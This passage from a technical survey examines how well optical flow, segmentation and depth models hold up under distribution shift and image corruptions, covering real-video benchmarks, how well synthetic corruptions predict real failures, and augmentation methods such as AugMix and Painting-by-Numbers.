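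But accuracy on the shifted datasets has risen. CCMR+ averages 79.9%, compared with 74.8% for RAFT and 69.2% for FlowNet2, which has the highest effective robustness. Newer models gain less on unfamiliar data than their progress on FlyingThings3D suggests, but for most purposes CCMR+ or MS-RAFT+ is still a better choice than FlowNet2.

### Which designs transfer better?

Attention lets a network combine information from distant parts of an image. Bauer and colleagues compared three pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they have an attention module, and effective robustness was lower with attention in every pair. It fell from 1.69 for RAFT to 0.96 for GMA, from 1.16 for MatchFlow without attention to 0.49 with it, and from 0.78 for MS-RAFT+ to 0.40 for CCMR+. Bauer and colleagues suggest that attention may bring in irrelevant details from far away in the image, or that it may need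 more training data.

These differences are small enough that training alone could explain them. For the versions of RAFT that Bauer and colleagues retrained, the average effective robustness implied by the fitted lines falls from about 1.8 points after 100,000 training steps to 1.0 after 400,000. This drop is larger than the difference in any of the three pairs, even though the architecture is the same. SKFlow also includes GMA's attention module but still scores 1.76, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to its larger convolution filters.

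They also favour multi-scale designs, which estimate motion at a coarse resolution and then refine it at finer ones. The best evidence comes from GMFlow+, where adding a finer matching stage raised effective robustness from −10.55 to −3.09. MS-RAFT+, a multi-scale version of RAFT, is above the trend on all six datasets, but its average effective robustness of 0.78 is below RAFT's 1.69. The multi-scale design therefore seems to have improved RAFT's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

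Size matters little. RPKNet has 2.8 million weights and FlowNet2 has 163 million, and both are well above the trend.

More varied training data has a clearer benefit. Models that completed the Sintel stage follow a higher line than those that stopped at FlyingThings3D. Some of that gain on Driving and VIPER probably comes from the real street scenes in the Sintel stage.

A model that transfers well to one dataset may not transfer as well to another that looks similar. Model rankings by effective robustness agree fairly closely between Spring and HD1K (Kendall's τ of 0.66), although Spring is an animated film and HD1K shows real streets. They agree much less between HD1K and Driving (0.26), which both show streets. Bauer and colleagues suspect that motion length matters, since Spring and HD1K both contain mostly short movements. That can't be the whole explanation, because VIPER has many long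 movements and its ranking agrees with Spring's almost as closely (0.65).

### Testing on real video

Four of these six datasets are rendered, and the two real ones show only driving. Reijalt and colleagues therefore assembled 8,204 real frame pairs from three sources.

- TAP-Flow (3,757 pairs) comes from 30 varied videos in which people had already tracked points by hand. The two frames of a pair are three to six frames apart, and only points visible in both count.
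- Slow Flow (3,447 pairs) comes from high-speed cameras. Motion between consecutive frames is so small that software can reconstruct it accurately and add it up over longer intervals. It includes motion blur and displacements of hundreds of pixels.
- FlowFactor (1,000 pairs) is new and isolates four difficulties, with 250 pairs for each.

FlowFactor's large-displacement pairs contain movements of at least 25 pixels. In the occlusion pairs, the marked points leave the picture or disappear behind another object. The repetitive-texture pairs contain many similar-looking places that a model could confuse. In the lighting pairs, the brightness, shadows or glare change but nothing moves, so the correct flow is zero everywhere.

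For the other three categories, annotators marked five points per pair. To check their precision, Reijalt and colleagues asked five people to mark 100 of the points again. The new positions were 0.58 pixels away on average, well within the 3 pixels that KITTI's outlier rule allows.

They also checked whether five points are enough to rank models. For 60 frame pairs from the tracked videos, they drew two separate sets of five points and ranked the models on each. The rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

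Both checks are reassuring, but annotators chose points that were easy to mark, such as bright spots and edges. Plain surfaces are harder for flow models and harder to label, so FlowFactor probably underrepresents them. The second check couldn't detect this, because both sets of points came from the same kind of annotation.

### Better than RAFT, but not on real video

Reijalt and colleagues tested FlyingThings3D checkpoints of about 40 models. Across all the models, lower error on KITTI, Sintel and Spring generally goes with lower error on real video. But among models that beat RAFT on these benchmarks, error on real video stays level or rises. The table gives outlier rates in percent for some of the models, so lower is better.

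| Model | KITTI | FlowFactor | Slow Flow | TAP-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 30.5 | 33.4 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| RAFT | 17.0 | 16.6 | 29.4 | 33.4 |
| GMA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 28.9 | 36.1 |
| FlowFormer | 15.0 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 34.9 |
| RPKNet | 13.0 | 14.4 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| SEA-RAFT (L) | 12.4 | 20.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| DPFlow | 11.1 | 15.5 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| WAFT | 10.1 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 37.8 |

The published tables list 19 models that beat RAFT on KITTI and have results on all three real datasets. Eleven of them also have a lower average error than RAFT on real video, though several only barely. The best is RPKNet, with an average error of 24.3%, compared with 26.5% for RAFT.

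For these 19 models, error on KITTI and average error on real video have a rank correlation of −0.18. Without the three versions of SEA-RAFT, which do especially badly on real video, the correlation is almost exactly zero. The evidence that progress has stalled is therefore stronger than the evidence that newer models have become worse.

The most extreme case is Slow Flow, where FlowNet2, from 2017, does slightly better than RAFT, even though its outlier rate on KITTI is nearly twice RAFT's.

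### Lighting and large movements

Of the four FlowFactor categories, lighting and large displacement best predict how models rank on Slow Flow, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Reijalt and colleagues infer that improving robustness to these two factors is particularly important for real-world accuracy. The correlations alone don't show this, because a generally weak model tends to do badly on everything.

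Models with similar KITTI scores can differ greatly in a single category. The small version of SEA-RAFT has an outlier rate of 14.7% on KITTI, slightly better than GMA's 16.5%. On the lighting pairs, its outlier rate is 22.2%, while GMA's is 7.4%. The lighting score has a weakness, though, because a model that always predicts zero motion would get a perfect score.

No model is best under every condition. WAFT has the lowest error on lighting (1.0%) and occlusion (14.0%), but it gets 29.7% of points wrong under large displacement. FlowFormer gets 6.5% wrong under large displacement, compared with 28.2% for RAFT, but does worse than RAFT on lighting. FlowFormer's large-displacement result also complicates the case against attention, because attention may help a model find distant matches.

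Reijalt and colleagues report a trade-off among the strongest models, where better results on large displacement and repetitive texture go with worse results on lighting and occlusion. Their selection method probably exaggerates this trade-off. They included every model near the top in at least one category, so a model that was weak on lighting could be included only if it was strong in another category. This lowers the correlations between categories even if the abilities are unrelated.

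More synthetic data doesn't reliably help. Some newer models also train on TartanAir, which has over a million rendered frame pairs, but the most accurate models on FlowFactor use only FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D or add a small amount of more realistic data. Because this compares different models with different training sets, it can't show how TartanAir would affect any one of them. The pattern fits reasonably well with Bauer and colleagues' finding that the Sintel stage helps, because that stage adds variety more than volume.

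### Do flow models remember objects?

Long, Hu and Lang (2025), in *Shape and Texture*, found evidence that trained optical flow models depend on the objects they have seen, even though matching points doesn't require recognising objects. They edited images from KITTI and Sintel by giving objects a new texture, enlarging them or adding new objects. To change a texture, they used an image generator on one frame and carried the result over to the other along the true flow.

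Enlarging an object by a factor θ changes the correct flow from f to

$$f' = \theta f + (\theta - 1)(c_1 - c_2)$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the object's centre in the two frames. If a person's centre moves 10 pixels to the right and a hand moves 14, doubling the person's size leaves the centre's motion at 10 and increases the hand's to 18.

The table gives the end-point error in pixels on the clean version of Sintel, for checkpoints that had already trained on Sintel.

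| Change | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texture | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Enlarged object | 1.76 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| Added object, seen in training | 2.24 | 2.31 | 2.27 |
| Added object, not seen in training | 6.80 | 6.72 | 6.94 |

Long and colleagues conclude that flow models are more sensitive to shape than to texture. The results suggest this, but enlarging an object also makes its parts move further, as with the hand above, and errors tend to grow with motion. There is also no common scale for comparing the size of a texture change with the size of a shape change.

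The difference between the two kinds of added object is more convincing. On KITTI, the seen objects came from the dataset and the unseen ones were real objects that it doesn't contain (Long, *Analysis and Improvement of Optical Flow Methods with a Focus on Robustness*, 2025). Models often failed to detect any of an unseen object's motion, even though it moved in a straight line with nothing in front of it. These failures were less common on Sintel, and Long and colleagues suggest that training on more varied scenes could reduce them further.

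### Borrowing knowledge from a depth model

Labelled flow data is scarce, but depth models have learned from millions of ordinary photographs. *FlowSeek* (Poggi and Tosi, 2025) combines SEA-RAFT's design with Depth Anything V2 to use some of what they learned.

Depth is useful because near points in a static scene shift further in the image than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. Any small camera movement combines three shifts and three rotations, so the flow of a static scene is a weighted sum of six patterns. FlowSeek calculates these patterns from the predicted depth and gives them to the flow network as a starting point. It splits the six patterns into eight so that it can calculate them without the focal length.

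The large version of FlowSeek is more accurate than SEA-RAFT on Sintel and KITTI, which neither model trained on. Its end-point error is 2.18 on Sintel's harder version, which includes fog and motion blur, and its outlier rate on KITTI is 11.2%. SEA-RAFT's published figures are 3.37 and 12.7%. For a fairer comparison, Poggi and Tosi retrained SEA-RAFT on a single graphics processor, as they had trained FlowSeek, and got 2.73 and 13.5%, both still worse than FlowSeek's results.

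On Spring, the large versions are practically tied, both with 3.84% of pixels off by more than 1 pixel. On LayeredFlow, a dataset with many transparent and reflective surfaces, FlowSeek lowers the end-point error from 10.99 to 8.30, but 69% of pixels are still off by more than 1 pixel.

The motion patterns assume that nothing in the scene moves by itself. Poggi and Tosi also trained a version that uses the plain depth map instead. After both were fine-tuned on KITTI, the version with motion patterns had a slightly lower outlier rate on static areas (1.96% against 2.07%) but a higher one on moving objects (9.07% against 8.61%).

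In tests by Reijalt and colleagues, the smallest version of FlowSeek has outlier rates of 23.1% on FlowFactor, 30.3% on Slow Flow and 32.9% on TAP-Flow. It clearly beats the small SEA-RAFT on all three, but RAFT is better than FlowSeek on FlowFactor and Slow Flow and half a percentage point worse on TAP-Flow.

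## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures on real images?

A developer who tests a model on images with synthetic fog usually wants to know how it will perform in real fog. Whether the test helps depends on three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

- Appearance: the corrupted images look like photographs taken in the real condition. Checking this requires real images of the condition, but no vision model.
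- Ranking: the models that do best under the synthetic corruption also do best in the real condition. Checking this requires scores for many models on both kinds of image. It also requires their clean scores, because a generally good model tends to do well on both.
- Size of the loss: a model loses about as much accuracy under the corruption as in the real condition. Checking this requires labelled images of similar scenes from the same camera in good and bad conditions.

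A corruption can pass one of these tests and fail another. If every model scored 20 points lower in synthetic fog than in real fog, the synthetic scores would rank the models correctly but overstate each model's loss by 20 points.

### Ranking segmentation models

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking claim directly on segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, with 26 combinations of architecture and backbone. They measured each model's mIoU on ACDC's real images of fog, night, rain and snow, and on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3.

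The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores. The last column converts each correlation into the share of model pairs that both tests would rank in the same order (50% by chance), assuming normally distributed scores.

| Synthetic corruption | Real images | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
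| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, though not for every condition. A model's average score over the 15 corruptions is good enough for shortlisting, but ranking by it would still put almost one pair of models in four in the wrong order. A model's worst score over the corruptions correlates slightly better with its performance on ACDC than its average score does.

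The snow result shows that how realistic a corruption looks has little to do with how well it ranks models. Synthetic snow best predicts how the models rank on real images, although Agnihotri and colleagues point out that it looks different from real snow. ImageNet-C puts flakes in the air, whereas much of the difficulty in ACDC comes from snow lying on roads and pavements.

Synthetic frost also seems to predict performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, although it is just a picture of frost laid over the image. This difference could be due to chance. With 26 models, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the models share a design.

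A simpler explanation for the low correlation at night is that ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. We therefore can't tell from this result whether synthetic darkness would predict failures at night better. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* discusses the same comparison and argues that even the weak correlations strengthen the case for synthetic tests over collecting real images. That claim is too strong for fog and night. A developer who used the synthetic fog scores to choose between two models for foggy roads would pick the better one only slightly more often than by tossing a coin.

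### Does clean accuracy explain the correlation?

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the scores themselves, without controlling for accuracy on clean images. A partial correlation would do this. With s for the synthetic score, a for the ACDC score and c for the clean score, it is

$$r_{sa \cdot c} = \frac{r_{sa} - r_{sc}\,r_{ac}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{ac}^2)}}$$

The overall correlation r_sa is 0.759, but the study doesn't report how clean accuracy correlates with either score. If both of those correlations were 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.68, and most of the relationship would remain. The partial correlation would fall to 0.53 if they were 0.7, and to 0.13 if they were 0.85. In that last case, a developer would learn almost nothing from the synthetic test beyond what the clean test showed.

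Other results give a rough idea of which case is more likely. Among the five networks from Kamann and Rother's study in the segmentation table above, clean mIoU and mean mIoU under corruption have a correlation of 0.55. If clean mIoU had the same correlation with ACDC scores, the partial correlation would be 0.65. But five networks are far too few to settle the matter, and clean mIoU may predict ACDC scores better or worse than it predicts scores on corrupted images.

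### The negative result for classification

Taori and colleagues did control for clean accuracy, and their results were much less encouraging. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, including 86 with training or a design meant to improve robustness. Seven of their 213 test conditions were natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. Four of these shifts are new datasets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. Two more score a model on its worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. The last, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

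They asked whether models that resist corruption better than their clean accuracy predicts also have effective robustness on the natural shifts. The table shows the correlations for the four new datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new web photographs | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual poses | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | video frames | 0.61 |
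| YTBB-Robust | YouTube video frames | 0.52 |

There was no correlation on ImageNet-A, and corruption robustness did not help to predict the worst-frame results either.

Video frames often contain real motion blur and compression damage, which may be why the two video datasets show higher correlations. Consistent with this, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points. But training on greyscale images also raised it, by 1.8 points, which compression doesn't explain.

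Some corruptions, including brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on the new datasets better than others. But models trained on either of these two gained little effective robustness on those datasets. A corruption can therefore help predict failures even if training on it doesn't fix them.

At about the same time, Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural shifts and, according to Taori and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. In another study from that time, Hendrycks and colleagues found a counterexample in ImageNet-R, their collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Taori and colleagues confirmed that a model trained on artificially distorted images had substantial effective robustness there (11.2 points). Training on synthetic distortions can therefore help with some natural shifts, perhaps especially those that change texture.

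A more basic limit of the negative result is that ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain new photographs of ordinary objects, which were not chosen for fog, noise or darkness. The study therefore shows that robustness to corruption is a poor predictor of robustness in general, but it gives much less evidence on whether synthetic fog predicts failures in real fog. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results to argue that research on corruptions should stop.

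The difference in method also explains part of the apparent conflict with the ACDC study. Among ordinary classifiers, clean accuracy accounts for 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet and almost all of it on ImageNetV2 (after a logit transformation). Corruption scores also follow clean accuracy, so the raw scores would probably have correlated strongly with accuracy on these two datasets too.

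### Noisy frames in KITTI

For optical flow, Oei and colleagues checked whether the noise results in RobustSpring carry over to real driving images. They used a standard estimator to pick the noisiest 10% of KITTI's frames. These frames have no clean counterparts, so a stability score is impossible. Instead, they compared each model's error on the noisy frames with its error on the rest and divided by its ordinary error on the dataset:

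$$\frac{EPE_{noisy} - EPE_{rest}}{EPE_{clean}}$$

Oei and colleagues compared this with the stability score under synthetic noise, also divided by clean error. Models with low ratios on RobustSpring had low ratios on KITTI too, except FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected. They suspect FlowFormer memorized some of KITTI during training.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. It covers only noise, and a tenth of KITTI's 200 labelled training scenes is only 20 scenes. The noisy frames also show different streets from the rest, so noise may not cause the whole difference in error. Some of the selected frames may not even be noisy, because such estimators can count fine texture, such as gravel or leaves, as noise.

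Dividing by clean error also makes inaccurate models such as SPyNet look robust. A model that is inaccurate on both Spring and KITTI tends to get a low ratio on both, regardless of how noise affects it, so some of the agreement between the two datasets may come from the division.

The synthetic and real results agree less well for lighting. SEA-RAFT is the most stable of the nine flow models under RobustSpring's brightness change, but its small version does much worse than GMA on FlowFactor's real lighting changes. The two tests use different SEA-RAFT checkpoints, and RobustSpring brightens both frames equally, while the light in FlowFactor changes from one frame to the next.

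### Depth in real darkness

Kong and colleagues assessed how realistic RoboDepth's simulated corruptions are by comparing them with images from ACDC, nuScenes, Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes. Of these datasets, only ACDC and nuScenes include real bad weather. Cityscapes excludes bad weather, and the fog in Foggy Cityscapes is synthetic, so a match with it would show only that two simulations produce similar images.

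Even if synthetic corruptions look very similar to real ones, depth models may not make the same errors on both. Checking this requires true depths for real images taken in bad conditions, and ACDC has segmentation labels but no measured depths.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of newer depth models, OpenDepth did best, followed by Depth Anything V2 and then Depth Pro, both in KITTI-C's synthetic darkness and on real night images from nuScenes. But OpenDepth's error was only 3% lower than Depth Anything V2's in synthetic darkness, compared with 28% lower on the real night images. The two figures use different error measures, and three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have considered the top two models practically equal.

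### How large will the loss be?

Scores on synthetic and real corruptions can be highly correlated even when the drops in score differ in size. In Kamann and Rother's tests, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone scored 55.1% mIoU in synthetic fog and 11.9% in synthetic snow, averaged over the severity levels. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes in real conditions, it scored 45.7% in fog and 42.0% in snow.

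Synthetic snow causes a severe loss of accuracy and synthetic fog a moderate one, but on real images the two conditions are almost equally hard. Synthetic snow also ranked models most accurately in the ACDC study, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how much accuracy they will lose.

These scores come from separately trained networks, and ACDC differs from Cityscapes in country and camera. Those differences probably lower the ACDC scores, so they can't explain why the model did so much better in real snow than in synthetic snow.

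The predicted loss in performance also depends on which severity the tester picks. Agnihotri and colleagues used severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. That is reasonable for comparing models, but "severity 3 snow" doesn't correspond to a known amount of real snow.

Fog is easier to calibrate if the simulation uses distance. In the fog equation, β = 0.03 per metre means that 5% of an object's light remains after 100 metres. Weather stations measure visibility in much the same way, so a tester could match β to the fog on a particular road, which isn't possible with ImageNet-C's fog.

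### Why real conditions are different

Most synthetic corruptions change one thing at a time, while real night or rain changes several at once. A camera needs a longer exposure in the dark, which adds motion blur. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a cyclist 10 metres away who crosses the view at 5 metres per second is blurred over 0.35 pixels in a 1/1000-second exposure and about 12 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure. The camera also amplifies noise along with the weak signal, and headlights and street lamps may turn parts of the image pure white. A model that copes with darkness, blur and noise separately may still fail when they occur together.

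Cameras also process images before saving them, usually by filling in missing colours, reducing noise, sharpening and compressing. The Gaussian noise in RobustSpring is independent at every pixel, but even a 3 × 3 average would reduce noise with a standard deviation of 0.115 to one of 0.038 and make neighbouring pixels vary together. The remaining noise looks more like faint blotches than grain. A model that fails on sharp, independent noise might therefore handle a real night photograph better than the test suggests, or the blotches might cause errors.

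The way cameras store brightness affects weather simulations too. A saved pixel value is roughly proportional to the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. Fog mixes light before the camera applies this curve, but a program that works on saved images mixes the values afterwards. For the dark car at 10 metres in the earlier fog example, mixing the saved values gives 0.36, while converting them to light, adding the fog and converting back gives 0.46. Even a simulation with perfect depth can therefore make a nearby car look too dark and too easy to see.

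Finally, weather changes the scene as well as the image. A wet road reflects headlights, snow hides kerbs and lane markings, and people carry umbrellas or leave their bicycles at home. Drivers slow down in fog, which reduces the motion a flow model has to estimate. Adding synthetic rain to a photograph of a sunny street leaves the asphalt dry, the shadows sharp and the cyclists in T-shirts.

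## Which changes to training and testing improve robustness?

The most direct way to make a model robust to noise is to add noise to its training images, but the model may then learn to handle only that kind of noise. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on one kind of noise did badly on others, and adds that it may be hard to identify every source of corruption in advance. Developers therefore look for augmentations (alterations of the training images) that also help with corruptions the model hasn't seen.

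### AugMix

AugMix is an augmentation method for classifiers that combines simple operations, such as rotating an image, shearing it or reducing its number of tones. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *AugMix*, wanted varied training images, because networks tend to memorize a fixed alteration. Applying many operations in a row gives variety but quickly ruins the image. AugMix instead runs several short chains of operations separately and blends the results with the original:

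$$x_{mix} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,chain_i(x)$$

Here x is the original image, the weights w are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1.

The method also penalizes inconsistent predictions. The program makes two mixtures of each image, and the classifier predicts class probabilities for the original (p) and for the mixtures (p₁ and p₂). With M as the average of the three predictions, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

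$$JS = \frac{1}{3}\Big(KL(p \,\|\, M) + KL(p_1 \,\|\, M) + KL(p_2 \,\|\, M)\Big), \qquad KL(p \,\|\, M) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

If there are only two classes and the classifier gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.02. If the last probability drops to 0.4, the penalty rises to 0.11.

A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix for 180 epochs (passes through the training data) has an mCE of 65.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7% for the standard network. Its clean accuracy is 77.5%, more than a point higher than the standard network's. Longer training may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with and without AugMix, and mCE fell only from 76.7% to 72.8%. Their version probably also lacked the consistency penalty, because they used standard PyTorch modules and PyTorch's AugMix module only mixes images.

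Mixing images adds little computation, but the penalty roughly triples the computation in each training step because the network has to process three versions of every image.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar corruptions?

An augmentation may help mainly because it resembles the corruptions in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure this resemblance. They described each alteration by how it changes a network's internal features, then calculated how far a corruption c is from the most similar augmentation in a large sample A. In simplified form, this minimal sample distance is

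$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - f(c) \rVert$$

where f is the average change in the features. The minimum makes sense for a varied method such as AugMix, which may produce a few images that resemble a corruption even if most don't. Mintun and colleagues found a strong correlation between similarity and performance.

They also built ImageNet-C-bar, with ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Four are noise patterns (blue, brown, plasma and Perlin) that range from fine grain to clouds. The other six are a checkerboard, concentric waves, a single-frequency pattern, two kinds of sparkles, and distortion like that of light passing through rippling water.

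Yang and colleagues tested several augmentation methods on both sets and on ImageNet-3DCC, training a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs each time. The first column of scores is accuracy and the others are mCE, all in percent.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
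| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| CutMix | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image, and some of these operations, such as changes in brightness and contrast, are also in ImageNet-C. It lowers mCE by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but only 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, as Mintun and colleagues' findings would suggest. Mixup, which blends two training images, lowers mCE by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix also improves slightly more on ImageNet-C-bar. Gains can therefore carry over to unfamiliar corruptions, but the best method on ImageNet-C may not be the best elsewhere.

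DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. Kar and colleagues found that adding it to AugMix improved results much more on ImageNet-C than on 3D corruptions.

Some methods reduce mCE but make the classifier much less accurate on clean images, a loss that mCE alone does not show. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) trains a classifier on images that a second network distorts to make the classifier fail. With a second network designed to sharpen images, mCE fell from 82.4% to 79.6% and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 18.0% to 23.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. With one designed for compression, mCE fell to 78.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 60.3% and accuracy on ImageNetV2's new photographs fell from 63.0% to 48.1%.

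### Which alterations change the labels?

Adding noise to an image or changing its colours leaves its labels correct. Mixup blends two images, so it has to blend their labels in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% dog image and 30% cat image gets a label of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat.

In dense prediction, a program that mirrors a street photograph also has to mirror its segmentation or depth map. For optical flow, it must reverse the horizontal motion as well. If a cyclist's helmet moved 12 pixels right and 1 down, it moves 12 pixels left and 1 down in the mirrored frames. Rotating both frames rotates every flow vector by the same angle. Mirroring a stereo pair makes the left image look like the view from the right camera, so the program has to swap the two images.

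Enlarging an image can change the correct depth in metres even though nothing in the scene has moved. Magnifying a photograph by 1.25 enlarges objects as much as raising the focal length from 700 to 875 pixels. If the model assumes a fixed focal length, a car 20 metres away looks 16 metres away, so the program that enlarges the image should also divide the depth labels by 1.25.

AugMix's rotations and shifts are hard to use for dense prediction because the mixed image can show the same object in several places. An image of a bicycle can still be labeled "bicycle", but no single depth map fits every copy of the bicycle.

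### Painting-by-Numbers

Painting-by-Numbers avoids this problem by using the segmentation labels to alter the image. The program fills each class in the label map with a random colour, so the road might be purple and the cars green, then blends this painting P with the photograph I:

$$I' = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha) I$$

With α = 0.7, two patches of asphalt that differed in brightness by 0.1 now differ by 0.03. The outlines of the cars and the road stay where they were. Texture and colour become less reliable, so the network has to rely more on shape.

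Paintings must be blended with the original photographs to improve robustness. When Kamann and colleagues used pure paintings (α = 1) for half of the training images, the network learned to segment both photographs and paintings but became no more robust. They suspect that it treated the two as separate kinds of image. They therefore drew α at random from a range of 0.5–0.99 or 0.7–0.99, depending on the network, and still left half of the images unpainted.

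The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes for DeepLabv3+ with three backbones, before and after adding Painting-by-Numbers. The last column is the average over all 16 corruptions tested.

| Backbone | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Defocus blur | JPEG | Mean of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 9.6 → 17.4 | 47.7 → 56.5 | 47.0 → 41.4 | 20.3 → 17.6 | 32.3 → 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 → 76.1 | 10.7 → 35.7 | 56.2 → 61.0 | 55.2 → 53.5 | 23.4 → 21.3 | 37.1 → 46.0 |
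| Xception-41 | 77.8 → 78.5 | 27.9 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 65.7 | 54.9 → 54.2 | 38.5 → 15.7 | 44.6 → 50.8 |

The average gains are large for a method that adds only 2.5% to training time and barely changes clean mIoU, but they are mostly on images with noise or altered brightness, contrast or saturation. Blur smears the outlines that the network now depends on, and JPEG compression adds false ones. Kamann and colleagues describe most of the losses as marginal, but Xception-41 loses 22.8 points under JPEG compression. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) had already warned that augmentation rarely helps against every type of corruption.

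Another experiment supports the shape-based explanation. Kamann and colleagues replaced all cars in the test images with a flat average colour. The share of car pixels that the ResNet-50 version found rose from 24.5% with standard training to 78.6% with Painting-by-Numbers. The share for buildings, which have less distinctive outlines, fell from 88.9% to 51.2%.

None of the networks trained on noisy images, but Kamann and colleagues used Gaussian noise to choose the range of α, so the noise results are slightly less independent than they appear. All the tests used synthetic corruptions, so they don't show whether the method helps in real weather.

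### Training on 3D corruptions

Kar and colleagues also used their 3D corruptions for training. They took a DPT model trained on Omnidata to predict surface normals and trained it further, either on 2D corruptions alone or on 2D corruptions plus three kinds of 3D effect (refocusing, camera motion and lighting). The OASIS column, which covers ordinary web photographs, shows angular errors, and the other columns show absolute errors multiplied by 100.

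| Extra training | 2D corruptions | 3D corruptions | After Effects refocusing | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| 2D | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| 2D and 3D | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Adding the 3D effects lowered the error by another 9% on 3D corruptions and by 24% on the images refocused in After Effects. However, the extra training covered three of the 3D suite's eight corruption families, including refocusing. The After Effects result therefore does not measure robustness to unseen corruptions, and the 3D average measures it only partly.

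On real photographs from OASIS, the error was 4% higher than with 2D training alone. Kar and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy on ordinary images, and note that OASIS scores vary a lot because the dataset's labels are sparse. The results are consistent with no change, but they don't show a benefit for real photographs.

Refocusing adds only modest computation, and a program can calculate the lighting effects before training starts.

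### What won the RoboDepth Challenge?

*The RoboDepth Challenge* (Kong, Niu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether depth models could handle corruptions missing from their training. Teams started from pretrained networks and trained on KITTI for the outdoor contest or NYU Depth V2 for the indoor one. They could not train on the 18 test corruptions or on any operation that forms part of one.

The outdoor winner adapted AugMix by removing operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and used no noise or blur. The team also applied AugMix's consistency penalty to the depth maps for the original image and two mixtures. Mixing alone lowered AbsRel on the corrupted images from 0.170 to 0.146, and adding the penalty lowered it by about as much again, to 0.121.

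The indoor winner started from two strong existing models, AiT and MIM-Depth, and tried two augmentations. CutFlip cuts an image and its depth map at the same random height and swaps the upper and lower parts of each, which weakens the link between an object's vertical position in the image and its distance. MAEMix hides patches of an image, has a network fill them in, and blends the result with the original. The team also tried image restoration, which uses other networks to denoise, deblur or sharpen the image before it goes into the depth model. The table shows δ1 on corrupted images, in percent.

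| Change | AiT | MIM-Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| CutFlip | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| MAEMix | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| CutFlip and MAEMix | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| Image restoration at test time | 92.2 | 92.9 |

Combining the two models raised δ1 to 94.0%, compared with 65.5% for the contest's baseline, DepthFormer. Most of that lead came from the choice of model, because AiT reached 90.3% before the team changed anything. The augmentations didn't help AiT.

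The restoration result also needs some caution. Restormer, the main restoration network, was trained to remove noise, blur and rain, so the system had training on some of the types of corruption in the test even if the depth model didn't. The team also sorted the test images by corruption type beforehand. A robot would have to do this sorting itself and run at least one extra network on every image.

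### Adapting the model at test time

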